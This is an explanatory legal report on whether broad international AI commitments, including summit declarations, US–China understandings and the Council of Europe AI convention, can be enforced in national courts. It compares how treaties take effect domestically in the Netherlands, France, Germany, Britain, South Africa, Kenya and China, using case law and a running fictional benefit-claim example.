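# Can vague international AI commitments be enforced in national courts?

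## What has been promised about AI, and what a court must find before enforcing it

Governments have made international commitments about artificial intelligence in recommendations of international organisations, summit declarations, memoranda between two governments, and a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI convention), which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of the wording is broad: AI should be safe and transparent, respect human rights, and be overseen by humans. Whether a national court can enforce such a commitment depends on the legal form and precision of the text and on how the country's constitution treats international law. A state can owe a duty to other states without giving its own citizens a claim they can bring in court.

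The discussion below uses a fictional case as a running example. Lena applies to a public agency for a disability benefit. The agency's AI system gives her application a low score, and a caseworker who sees little besides the score refuses the benefit. The refusal letter explains the decision in one standard sentence. Lena's government has signed or endorsed several international texts on transparent and accountable AI, and she wants a judge to hold the government to them.

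### The commitments, from weakest to strongest

The AI commitment that drew the most attention in late 2026 is also the one a court would find hardest to enforce. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" for AI were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even the adjective is uncertain, since BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum" instead of "joint". It adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

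The military part of the understanding comes from one person, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on it (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI systems make (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

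The understanding could be binding even without a signed paper. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but its Article 3 preserves whatever legal force unwritten ones have. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given to a Danish diplomat. The judges in that case had the minister's actual words, which he had given in answer to a specific request. The record for Shenzhen is a television interview and two national accounts that differ. The leaders most likely meant to send a political signal, and a judge who thought otherwise would still have no text to apply.

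Their September meeting in Washington did leave something in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as its seventh item an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, together with a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". One can check whether the talks take place, but the agreement is a promise between governments about diplomacy, and nothing in it concerns a person in Lena's position.

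Governments have also made commitments in summit declarations. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union issued the first at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In the Bletchley Declaration the governments undertook to build policies on the risks of advanced AI while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That clause lets every signatory carry on as before. The signatories of the Paris statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Lawyers use the term soft law for such declarations, and for recommendations and other international texts that are not legally binding. These texts have no ratification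 procedure.

Memoranda of understanding between two governments are usually not meant to be legally binding, even though their numbered paragraphs and signatures make them look more like contracts. Drafters who want to avoid making a treaty usually write "will" where a treaty has "shall", call the two sides "participants" instead of "parties", and often add a sentence saying that the document creates no legal obligations. The Technology Prosperity Deal that Britain and the United States signed in September 2025, which covers AI among other technologies, is a memorandum of this sort. Such wording would count against a claimant who asked a court to enforce the memorandum, because it shows that the governments did not intend to be legally bound.

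The recommendations of international organisations are also soft law, though they carry a little more weight because the organisation adopts them under its founding treaty and usually follows up on them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. One of its principles is that "AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights" and democratic values. The OECD's founding treaty distinguishes decisions, which bind members, from recommendations, which do not, so the OECD chose the non-binding form deliberately.

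UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It contains the statement that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", which is close to what Bessent described five years later. UNESCO invited its members to apply the text "on a voluntary basis". One binding duty does apply, because UNESCO's constitution requires each member to submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities, normally within a year. The duty ends with the submission, and the authorities may then do nothing.

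Under the OECD text, people harmed by an AI system should have enough information to challenge the result, which is more or less exactly what Lena lacks. A soft-law text can therefore fit a case better than a treaty does and still give a judge no rule to enforce.

The AI convention is the only text in this group meant to create legal duties. (Pledges by AI companies, which are a matter for contract and consumer law more than treaty law, come later in this report.) The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 as No. 225 in its treaty series. Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces Article 1, under which "Each Party shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative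 or other measures". "Shall" signals an obligation, but the words after it leave each government to decide what to do.

The convention also provides little enforcement at the international level. Parties that disagree about its meaning must settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and each must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The convention creates no international body to which an individual could complain, so Lena would have to seek any remedy in her own country.

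### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

She cannot do so yet, because the AI convention is not in force. A treaty's text becomes a binding duty only after three steps, which press reports often treat as one.

A government that signs this treaty endorses the text and signals that it means to join. It then has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it either ratifies or makes clear that it will not. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty ("acceptance" and "approval" in this treaty's Article 30 have the same effect). It does this by depositing a document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, usually after its parliament has agreed. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, and for a new treaty that date depends on how many states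 have ratified.

The European Union signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

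Other signatories are at an earlier stage. The Swiss government decided in favour of ratifying in February 2025 and signed that March, but it is still drafting its implementing law, meaning a national or EU statute that carries out a treaty. The Swiss communications office, OFCOM, expects the public consultation on the draft in spring 2027. Ukraine signed in May 2025, but the convention can take effect there only after parliament ratifies it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025).

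In October 2026, the government-run Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, one ratification (the EU's) and no date of entry into force. The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same number of signatories when Albania signed on 15 June. No report of a further ratification had surfaced by early December.

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, and at least three of them must come from the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month that follows a three-month period after the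 fifth ratification. If four governments had deposited their ratifications in the last week of December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

Some websites report that the Council of Europe's AI convention is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) carries an August 2025 update reporting that the convention had passed the ratification threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. But the Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratifications before May 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France is not on the list of signatories. Anyone who plans to cite the convention in a legal argument should check an official table first, because a claim that relies on the wrong date will fail.

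Once the convention is in force, two rules of the Vienna Convention will govern what the parties owe each other. Article 26 makes every treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it" and requires them to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27 a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for a failure to perform. So a government cannot tell its treaty partners that its parliament was busy, or that a statute stood in the way. (The United States has signed the Vienna Convention without ever ratifying it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary international law.)

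Article 27 limits the excuses a state can give other states for not complying with a treaty. It does not require national courts to give effect to treaties, as people sometimes assume. Each state remains free to choose how it complies, whether by passing a statute, issuing a regulation, letting its courts apply the treaty text, or showing that existing law already meets the obligation. The declarations that parties and signatories have filed about private companies, reproduced in the Dutch table, show how much that freedom allows. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

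Suppose Lena's state has ratified the convention and it is in force, but her court dismisses her case because parliament never passed a law to carry it out. She has lost, even though other parties to the convention may have a good complaint against her state, which could not excuse itself by pointing to parliament's inaction.

### Six questions between the claimant and a judgment

Suppose the convention has entered into force and Lena's country has ratified it. She asks the court to overturn the refusal, arguing that the agency's use of the AI system breached the convention. The judge has six questions to settle, and it makes sense to take them in order because if her claim fails on an early one, the later ones usually no longer matter.

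A judge first asks whether the text binds the state at all. The title proves little, so judges look at the wording and the circumstances for signs that governments were taking on legal obligations. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers as an international agreement, although one of the ministers insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. The summit declarations and the OECD and UNESCO texts fail this test. As of December 2026, the AI convention also fails in every country, because it is not yet in force. EU law has one small exception to the rule that a treaty has no effect before it enters into force. In *Opel Austria* (1997), an EU court let a company challenge an import duty that clashed with a treaty the EU had ratified but that was not yet in force. The court allowed this only because everyone already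 knew the date on which the treaty would enter into force, and the AI convention has no such date.

Even a binding treaty may not be part of the law that a national judge applies. In a monist system, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a separate statute, so Lena could at least put the convention's text before the court. In a dualist system, a treaty changes domestic rights and duties only once a statute enacts it. Lena would have to sue under that statute, and if it gave her less than the treaty did, the judge would apply the narrower right. Real constitutions do not always fit neatly into either category. In many countries, including dualist ones, a claimant who cannot rely on the treaty directly can still invoke consistent interpretation, the rule that judges read national law, where its wording allows, so that it agrees with the state's international obligations. If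 the benefits statute obliges the agency to give "adequate reasons", Lena can argue that adequate reasons after an AI score must include something about the score.

Broad wording is most likely to defeat a claim at the next stage, when the judge asks whether the clause is definite enough to decide a case. European lawyers ask whether a clause has direct effect, meaning that a court can apply it without a national statute. American lawyers ask whether a treaty clause is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without an act of Congress. The two tests overlap but are not the same. If a clause barred authorities from refusing a benefit based on an automated score unless an official had reviewed the file, a judge could apply it directly to Lena's case. The convention instead requires each party to adopt measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements". To apply that,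 a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate, for which systems, and at whose expense, and many judges would regard those choices as the legislature's.

A clause must also protect the claimant, however precise it is. The convention's duty to report within two years is very precise, but it is owed to the other parties, so Lena's government would not violate any right of hers by missing the deadline. Judges look for signs that the drafters had individuals in mind, such as a reference to the persons affected or a right to lodge a complaint. Lena therefore has a stronger argument under the convention's provisions on remedies, which mention affected persons, than under its general principles.

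Lena must also be entitled to bring the claim. She needs a sufficient stake in the outcome, and she must sue the right defendant in the right court on time. She should meet these requirements, since she is appealing a refusal addressed to her. An advocacy group that challenged the scoring system as a whole, without a refused applicant, would often have a harder time. Some legal systems also require a private right of action, which is a person's legal entitlement to bring a claim for breach of the rule in question. This matters most to claimants who sue over the breach itself, for instance to get damages, and less to those who raise the treaty in an ordinary appeal. The dispute must also be justiciable, meaning suitable for a court to decide using legal standards. A benefit refusal plainly is. A claim that an army had left too little room for human judgment in an AI-assisted strike would probably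 fail on this ground in many countries, even if the claimant had a signed text from Shenzhen.

In a case like Lena's, the judge would normally annul the refusal and send the application back for a new decision. Judges in some legal systems can award the benefit themselves when the facts leave only one possible answer, and damages often need a separate legal basis. Few judges would feel entitled to order the government to set up the oversight system the convention envisages on the basis of a clause that leaves the choice of measures to the state. Even after an annulment, Lena may get the same low score if the agency feeds the same file into the same system, unless the court also requires an official to look at the application afresh or makes the agency disclose how the score came about.

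## How a treaty becomes law inside a country

The constitution of Lena's country determines whether ratification changes anything for the judge who hears her appeal. Constitutions differ on whether a judge needs a statute before applying a treaty, and on whether the treaty or the statute prevails if they conflict. These are separate questions, so a country can let judges apply treaties without a statute and still let statutes override them.

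### Ratification is enough: the Netherlands and France

A treaty that binds the Netherlands is part of Dutch law without a statute to incorporate it. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, published a memorandum in 2012 that dates this unwritten rule to 1919, the year of a Supreme Court judgment about a border treaty with Prussia. According to the memorandum, the rule applies in principle whether the treaty's clauses address only states or also bind individuals.

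Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution (English text in NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012) give treaty clauses priority over statutes only if the clauses are "binding on all persons". Once published, such a clause overrides any conflicting statute, whether older or newer. The judge does not apply the statute in that case, but it remains law. In 2020 a court in The Hague used this power to enforce the European Convention on Human Rights against the legislation behind a government system that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud.

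Article 120 of the same constitution forbids courts to review whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional. A Dutch judge can therefore refuse to apply an Act because it breaches a treaty, but not because it breaches the Dutch constitution.

Some Dutch politicians have long disliked the courts' power to set aside Acts of Parliament that conflict with treaty clauses binding on everyone. In 2012 Joost Taverne, a member of parliament, proposed to end this power by exempting Acts of Parliament from Article 94 of the constitution. Chébti calls the proposal "revolutionary", in Aristotle's sense of altering an existing constitution, in the essay *Rechterlijke toetsing aan een ieder verbindende internationale verdragsbepalingen*, on judicial review against treaties. The amendment never took effect. Parliament did pass a smaller reform, in force since July 2017, which requires the government to tell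 it which clauses could bind everyone when submitting a treaty for approval. Judges still decide for themselves whether a clause binds everyone, but anyone planning a lawsuit would want to read the government's statement first.

Article 55 of the French constitution of 1958 gives ratified and published treaties precedence over statutes, provided the other party also applies them. French courts took three decades to apply this rule fully. In January 1975 the Constitutional Council, reviewing a new abortion law, held that testing statutes against treaties was not its job. Four months later the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, did test a statute against a treaty in *Jacques Vabre*, a dispute about the tax on imported soluble coffee. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, did not do the same until *Nicolo* in October 1989. An appeal like Lena's,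 against a public agency, would normally go to the administrative courts. Before *Nicolo*, she could have lost there to a statute newer than the treaty she relied on, despite Article 55.

The French government needs an act of parliament before it ratifies a treaty that changes matters governed by statute. Since 1998 the Conseil d'État has also been willing to examine whether the government had one.

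In both countries, a claimant can rely on a treaty clause only if judges also find it definite enough to apply. The Dutch international law scholar Nollkaemper (2014) argues that courts have used this requirement, called direct effect, more often to shield national law from treaties than to enforce treaties.

### Germany's approving statute

Germany's parliament approves most important treaties by statute. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires this when a treaty regulates the country's political relations or touches matters of federal legislation. The statute is short, typically one sentence approving the treaty and another on entry into force, followed by the treaty text. It both permits ratification and brings the treaty into German law, so courts can apply the treaty's definite clauses once it is in force.

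The treaty then has the rank of an ordinary federal statute, so a later statute can override it. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in December 2015 that parliament may do this deliberately. A German taxpayer had earned part of his income in Turkey, and a treaty between the two countries exempted that part from German tax. A newer German statute allowed the exemption only if he proved that he had paid the Turkish tax or that Turkey had waived it. The judges upheld the statute, reasoning that in a democracy a newly elected parliament must be able to revise an earlier one's decisions. Turkey could still complain that Germany had broken the treaty.

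Suppose Germany ratified a treaty that barred fully automated refusals of benefits, and parliament later passed a statute allowing them. A German judge would first try to interpret the statute consistently with the treaty. If the wording made that impossible, the statute would prevail, and a claimant refused benefits by an automated system would lose. If the same conflict arose in the Netherlands, a Dutch judge would set the newer statute aside.

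### Britain: ministers make treaties, Parliament makes law

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that ministers now use without a statute. The courts do not let these treaties change anyone's rights in the UK, because otherwise a minister could legislate by signing a document abroad.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry*, reported in 1990. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, had propped up the price of tin by buying the metal for a buffer stock. It ran out of money in October 1985, leaving banks and metal brokers with claims of hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, including Britain, arguing among other things that international law made them liable for the Council's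 debts. The court rejected the claims. Britain had ratified the tin agreement, but Parliament had never enacted it, so the judges would not derive rights from it. Lord Oliver explained that the power to make treaties does not include a power to alter the law, or to give rights to individuals or take them away, without Parliament.

In *Miller* (2017) the same principle worked against the government. Ministers wanted to give notice that Britain was leaving the European Union without first obtaining an Act of Parliament. They can ordinarily leave treaties as freely as they make them, because neither step changes domestic law. The EU treaties were unusual because Parliament had passed the European Communities Act 1972, which gave EU law effect in Britain, so leaving would cut off rights that people already had. By eight votes to three, the Supreme Court held that ministers needed an Act. The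 majority described the dualist rule as a protection for Parliament, though a government can also cite it as a reason why nobody may sue.

The case closest to Lena's is *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, from July 2021. Several families challenged a reform that had stopped most families from claiming child tax credit for a third or later child. They relied partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Britain had ratified but not enacted. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Child Tax Credit* (2021), Lord Reed, the court's president, said that a treaty Parliament has not enacted is not part of UK law.

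Lord Reed also corrected some of his colleagues in the UK Supreme Court's *Regina (SC and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021). In an earlier benefits case, *Mathieson* (2015), Lord Wilson had remarked that the regulations at issue did not comply with the children's convention, and Lord Reed thought he had done so without proper regard to the law. The families' main argument in *SC* relied on a statute, the Human Rights Act 1998, which enacts most of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court considered that argument at length, under the articles on family life and discrimination, and rejected it on the merits. Their argument under the children's convention failed at the threshold because Parliament had not enacted that treaty.

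The children's convention has since become enforceable in Scotland, though still not in England. An Act of the Scottish Parliament that came into force in July 2024 lets people in Scotland rely on the convention against public authorities for a range of devolved functions.

A parliamentary vote on ratification is a separate matter from enactment. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it. Nothing in that procedure puts the treaty on the statute book. A British government could lay the AI convention before Parliament, wait out the 21 days, ratify, and leave the courts with no new rule to apply. By custom ministers pass whatever legislation a treaty needs before they ratify it, but they make the first judgment about what it needs, and they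 could well conclude that existing data protection and equality law is enough. (A treaty without a statute can still matter in some challenges to government decisions that cite it.)

### Why the labels mislead

The Netherlands is usually called monist and Britain dualist, and the terms fit those two countries fairly well, but they fit Germany badly. *International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015), the largest survey of its kind when it appeared, generally avoids both terms. When it does use them, it counts a country as monist if its treaties take direct effect on ratification without further action by the legislature, even if the legislature had to approve them beforehand. Germany seems to be monist by that definition, because its parliament acts before ratification. But many German lawyers would call their system dualist, because the treaty enters domestic law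 through a statute.

South Africa's constitution combines the two approaches. Under section 231, most treaties bind the country once both houses of parliament approve them by resolution, and they become domestic law when national legislation enacts them. The exception is a self-executing provision of an approved treaty, which is law without enactment unless it conflicts with the constitution or an Act of Parliament. South African courts have made little use of this exception. They have given an unenacted treaty force in another way, which may be the most useful precedent in this area for anyone with an AI claim.

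South Africa's prosecution service had an anti-corruption unit known as the Scorpions. Parliament dissolved it and created a replacement, the Hawks, inside the police. Hugh Glenister, a businessman, went to court. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's media summary of *Hugh Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa & Others* (2011), Justices Moseneke and Cameron wrote a joint majority judgment, three colleagues concurred, and four judges dissented.

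The majority began with section 7(2) of the constitution, which obliges the state to respect, protect, promote and fulfil the rights in the Bill of Rights. Corruption undermines those rights, so the state must take reasonable steps against it. The judges looked at the country's treaties to decide what counts as reasonable. The abstract of *Glenister v. President of the Republic of South Africa and Others* (2011) in the *International Law Reports* lists the UN Convention against Corruption along with southern African and African Union instruments. The UN convention requires anti-corruption bodies to have the "necessary independence", and the majority concluded that a state that had promised this to other states could not reasonably give its own people less. The Hawks were too exposed to political interference, so the legislation was invalid to that extent. The court gave Parliament eighteen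 months to fix it. Parliament amended the law in 2012, and the court struck down parts of the amended version in 2014.

Chief Justice Ngcobo, in the minority, objected that this indirectly made an unenacted treaty part of domestic law. The objection has some force, since Glenister won something that parliament had never written into a statute. The majority answered that it had enforced the constitution and had used the treaties only to help determine what the constitution required. It also left parliament free to choose where to put the unit and how to design it, as long as the unit was adequately independent.

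Article 26 of the AI convention similarly requires each party to have oversight mechanisms that work independently and impartially and have the powers and resources they need. If a country with a clause like section 7(2) ratified the convention and then put its AI regulator under the ministry that buys its AI systems, a claimant could make almost the same argument as Glenister. The hard part would be the first step, showing that weak oversight of AI endangers constitutional rights, as the judges thought corruption did.

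Kenya's 2010 constitution moved the country toward monism on paper. Under Article 2(6), any treaty that Kenya has ratified "shall form part of the law of Kenya under this Constitution". Judges soon disagreed about whether treaties could override statutes. In one early case, a High Court judge relied on a UN human rights treaty to rule against jailing a woman for an unpaid debt, although Kenyan legislation allowed it. Other judges read "under this Constitution" as giving treaties no priority over statutes. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Mitu-Bell*, a case about the demolition of homes near a Nairobi airport, that courts should apply relevant international law as long as it does not conflict with the constitution, local statutes or a final judicial decision. A Kenyan claimant can therefore cite a treaty that no statute has implemented, but a clear conflicting statute will defeat the claim.

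### How many countries go which way

Verdier and Versteeg coded the treaty rules of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. Over that period, national legal systems became more likely to give treaties direct effect and to rank them above domestic statutes. They also steadily widened the categories of treaty that need the legislature's approval before ratification. As a result, in a growing number of countries, the legislature's vote to approve an AI treaty would also make it law.

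In this survey, judges can still filter out individual clauses of treaties that have direct effect. Verdier and Versteeg's data include 22 countries whose courts a human rights index rated as not independent in 2011. Sixteen of them distinguished between treaties that courts can apply on their own and treaties that need legislation. The other six, Belarus, Iran, Morocco, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Ukraine, did not, which made them unusually open to treaties on paper. The formal rule therefore predicts little about what happens in court. Involving the legislature before ratification was also almost uncorrelated with democracy (0.06).

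The later study *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) extended the data to 108 countries and found that legal origins and colonial history account for most of the variation in the rules. A few models arose in Western Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, spread through the colonies and usually survived independence. Countries rarely left the model they had inherited, and those that did had usually been through a major political change. Kenya looks like an example, since it inherited the British rule and adopted Article 2(6) in a new constitution after the violence that followed its 2007 election. Knowing who colonised a country therefore allows a decent first guess at how its courts treat a treaty.

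### China

China's constitution contains no rule on the effect of treaties in court, so that depends on statutes and practice. It gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements.

In practice, Chinese judges apply a treaty when a statute provides for it. Under the Maritime Code and the Civil Aviation Law, for example, a treaty prevails where it differs from the statute. A similar clause once covered civil law generally, but the Civil Code that took effect in 2021 left it out. The Supreme People's Court filled much of that gap with an interpretation, in force since January 2024, that gives treaties priority in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. The court had been more cautious about trade disputes with government agencies. In 2002, after China joined the World Trade Organization,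 it directed judges to decide such cases under Chinese law and, where a provision had several reasonable readings, to choose the one that fitted the treaty.

Human rights treaties have fared much worse. China ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, but claimants have almost never persuaded Chinese courts to apply it directly.

China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law commits the state to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but adds that their implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. The statute on suits against the government also bars courts from accepting cases about acts of state in defence and diplomacy. If the United States and China turned the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty that kept humans involved in military decisions, no Chinese court would hear a private claim that the army had broken it. A claim under a treaty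 on, say, compensation for accidents caused by AI-piloted ships would have a real chance, because Chinese judges already apply treaties in that area. In American courts, a claim would depend on whether the treaty was self-executing.

### What a claim under the AI convention would need

The Netherlands, France and Germany take part in the AI convention through the EU, which has ratified it, so their judges will treat it as an EU agreement and apply the EU's own test. The national routes matter more for signatories outside the EU. The table assumes that the convention is in force and that the country has ratified it.

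| Signatory | What a judge needs before applying the convention itself | If a later statute conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Nothing further | The treaty normally prevails, with an exception for some deliberate departures by parliament |
| Ukraine | Nothing further, if parliament consented to the treaty | The treaty prevails |
| Japan | Nothing further | The treaty prevails |
| United Kingdom | An Act that enacts the convention | The later statute normally prevails |
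| Norway | A statute that enacts the convention | The later statute normally prevails, unless parliament gives the convention special rank |
| Canada | Legislation, federal or provincial depending on the subject | The later statute normally prevails |

In the first three countries, Lena could rely on the convention in court from the day it took effect there, and the next question would be whether its clauses are definite enough to apply. Switzerland is drafting an implementing law anyway. A judge in Zurich would probably start with that law and turn to the convention where the law was silent or unclear.

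In the other three, much depends on how the legislature writes its statute. Norway's Human Rights Act of 1999 makes several listed human rights treaties part of Norwegian law and ranks them above other statutes. If the Norwegian parliament added the AI convention to that list, judges would work from the treaty's own words, and Lena would be better placed in Oslo than a claimant in many monist countries. If it instead passed a law that only gave a regulator new powers, she could rely only on what that law gave her.

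In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that the federal parliament cannot legislate on provincial matters just because Canada has signed a treaty about them. Provinces run many disability benefits. If Lena's benefit were one of them, her province would have to make the rule she needed, no matter how thoroughly Ottawa had carried out the convention.

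## When a clause is definite enough for a judge to apply

If Lena's case were in a country like Switzerland or Japan, ratification would make every clause of the AI convention part of national law, including clauses that no judge could use to decide a case, such as a duty to consult other governments. Courts in such countries therefore go through a treaty clause by clause and apply only the clauses that have direct effect.

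Judges ask whether the states that made the treaty meant courts to apply the clause, whether its wording is clear enough for a judge to know what it requires, whether another body (usually the legislature) must act before courts can apply it, and whether it concerns individuals. In practice these questions overlap, because vague wording is usually why a legislature has to act first.

Judges can rarely settle whether a treaty is enforceable in national courts by looking at what the states intended. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice considered the claims of railway officials in Danzig, who had sued the Polish railways for pay under an agreement between Poland and the city. The Court accepted that states can intend a treaty to create rights that individuals enforce in national courts, and it found that intention in the agreement's terms. Few treaties are so clear, because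 negotiators come from countries with very different constitutions and seldom try to settle what each other's courts should do. A lot then depends on how a judge interprets a treaty that doesn't address the question.

### France: housing for migrants and the climate

In *GISTI and FAPIL*, a case about housing, the Conseil d'État (2012) laid down the test that French administrative judges now use. A French statute guarantees decent housing to people who live in France lawfully and permanently and cannot obtain it themselves. A 2008 decree defined "permanently" for foreigners. Those without a long-term resident card or equivalent needed one of five listed permits, two years of previous residence and at least two renewals. The list left out students, employees on assignment and holders of a "skills and talents" permit.

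GISTI, an immigrants' rights group, and FAPIL, a federation of housing associations, asked the court to annul this part of the decree. They relied on a 1949 International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on migrant workers. Under Article 6(1), each member state undertakes to treat lawful immigrants no less favourably than its own nationals in several matters, including housing and related court proceedings.

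The Conseil d'État held that a treaty clause has direct effect if it does more than govern relations between states and needs no further act to produce effects for individuals. Judges decide this by looking at the parties' expressed intention, the general scheme of the treaty, and the clause's content and wording. The court added that a clause can meet this test even if it places the duty on states.

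That addition matters a great deal in practice, because treaty drafters nearly always write "Each Party shall" or "States Parties undertake". French administrative judges had often taken such an opening as a sign that the clause bound states only towards each other. Since 2012 they have had to read on. (The AI convention uses "Each Party shall" throughout.)

The ILO clause was definite enough to apply because it promises equal treatment, and French law already fixes what French nationals get. A judge therefore need not decide how much housing is enough. Nationals faced no two-year wait, so the decree could not impose one on the migrant workers whom the convention covers. The Conseil d'État annulled the provision but delayed the effect until 1 October 2012 to give the government time to replace it. The judges also found that leaving out three of the permits breached the French principle of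 equality, so the claimants would have partly won even without the treaty.

Eight years later the same court refused direct effect to the Paris Agreement on climate change, in *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (Conseil d'État, 2020). In November 2018 Grande-Synthe, a coastal town near Dunkirk that faces a growing risk of flooding, asked the president, the prime minister and the environment minister for stronger climate measures. They did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal, and the town sued. It relied partly on Article 2 of the agreement, under which the parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

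Those figures are more precise than anything in the ILO clause, but the Conseil d'État held that the agreement's clauses need further acts before they have effects for individuals. The judges gave little explanation, but the articles they quoted show why. The temperature limit applies to the whole planet, and each party decides its own contribution in light of equity and its capacities. A French judge cannot work out from Article 2 how many tonnes of carbon dioxide France may emit. To pass the test, a clause has to be precise about what the particular state must do.

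The town's complaint that France was doing too little to adapt to climate change relied only on Article 2, and the court dismissed it in two sentences. Its complaint about emissions succeeded because a French statute set its own target, a 40% cut between 1990 and 2030, and the court read that statute in light of the agreement. In 2021 the court ordered the government to take further measures by 31 March 2022, according to *Greenhouse gas emissions* (Conseil d'État).

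In France, a claimant cannot use a clause without direct effect even to attack a government regulation, although the judge would only have to compare two texts. The Conseil d'État took that position in 1997, in an earlier case that GISTI brought. Chauvaux and Girardot (1997), in *Les clauses d'un traité international dépourvues d'effet direct ne peuvent être invoquées*, explain why litigants kept trying to use such clauses. Ordinary courts could not then hear a constitutional challenge to a statute, so a treaty was the only effective basis for attacking one. Since 2010, litigants have been able to challenge statutes under the constitution.

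French courts also disagree with each other about particular clauses. *L'effet direct de la Charte sociale européenne* lists a series of Cour de cassation rulings, from April 2010 onwards, that gave direct effect to the articles on trade unions and collective bargaining in the revised European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on social rights. The disagreement is over Article 24, which gives workers dismissed without a valid reason a right to "adequate compensation or other appropriate relief". The Conseil d'État gave that article direct effect in 2014. The Cour de cassation refused to do so in 2019, when asked about a statutory cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, because the article left states too much room, and it confirmed the refusal in 2022. So in France, a dismissed employee of a public body can rely on Article 24 but an employee of a private company cannot. The word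 "adequate" is also common in the AI convention.

### The Dutch smoking ban

The Netherlands banned smoking in cafés, bars and restaurants on 1 July 2008. Three years later the government exempted cafés smaller than 70 square metres that had no staff. CAN, a pressure group of non-smokers, went to court, arguing that the exemption breached Article 8(2) of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty that the Netherlands had ratified.

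In March 2013 a Dutch appeal court ruled for CAN, which had lost at first instance, on a clause that does not look like something a judge could apply. Article 8(2) obliges each party to adopt "effective legislative, executive, administrative and/or other measures, providing for protection from exposure" to tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and "indoor public places", and it leaves the choice of measures to states. *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands* (Tobacco Control Laws), an entry in an online database of tobacco litigation, reports that the appeal court gave the clause direct effect despite the flexibility in other parts of the treaty.

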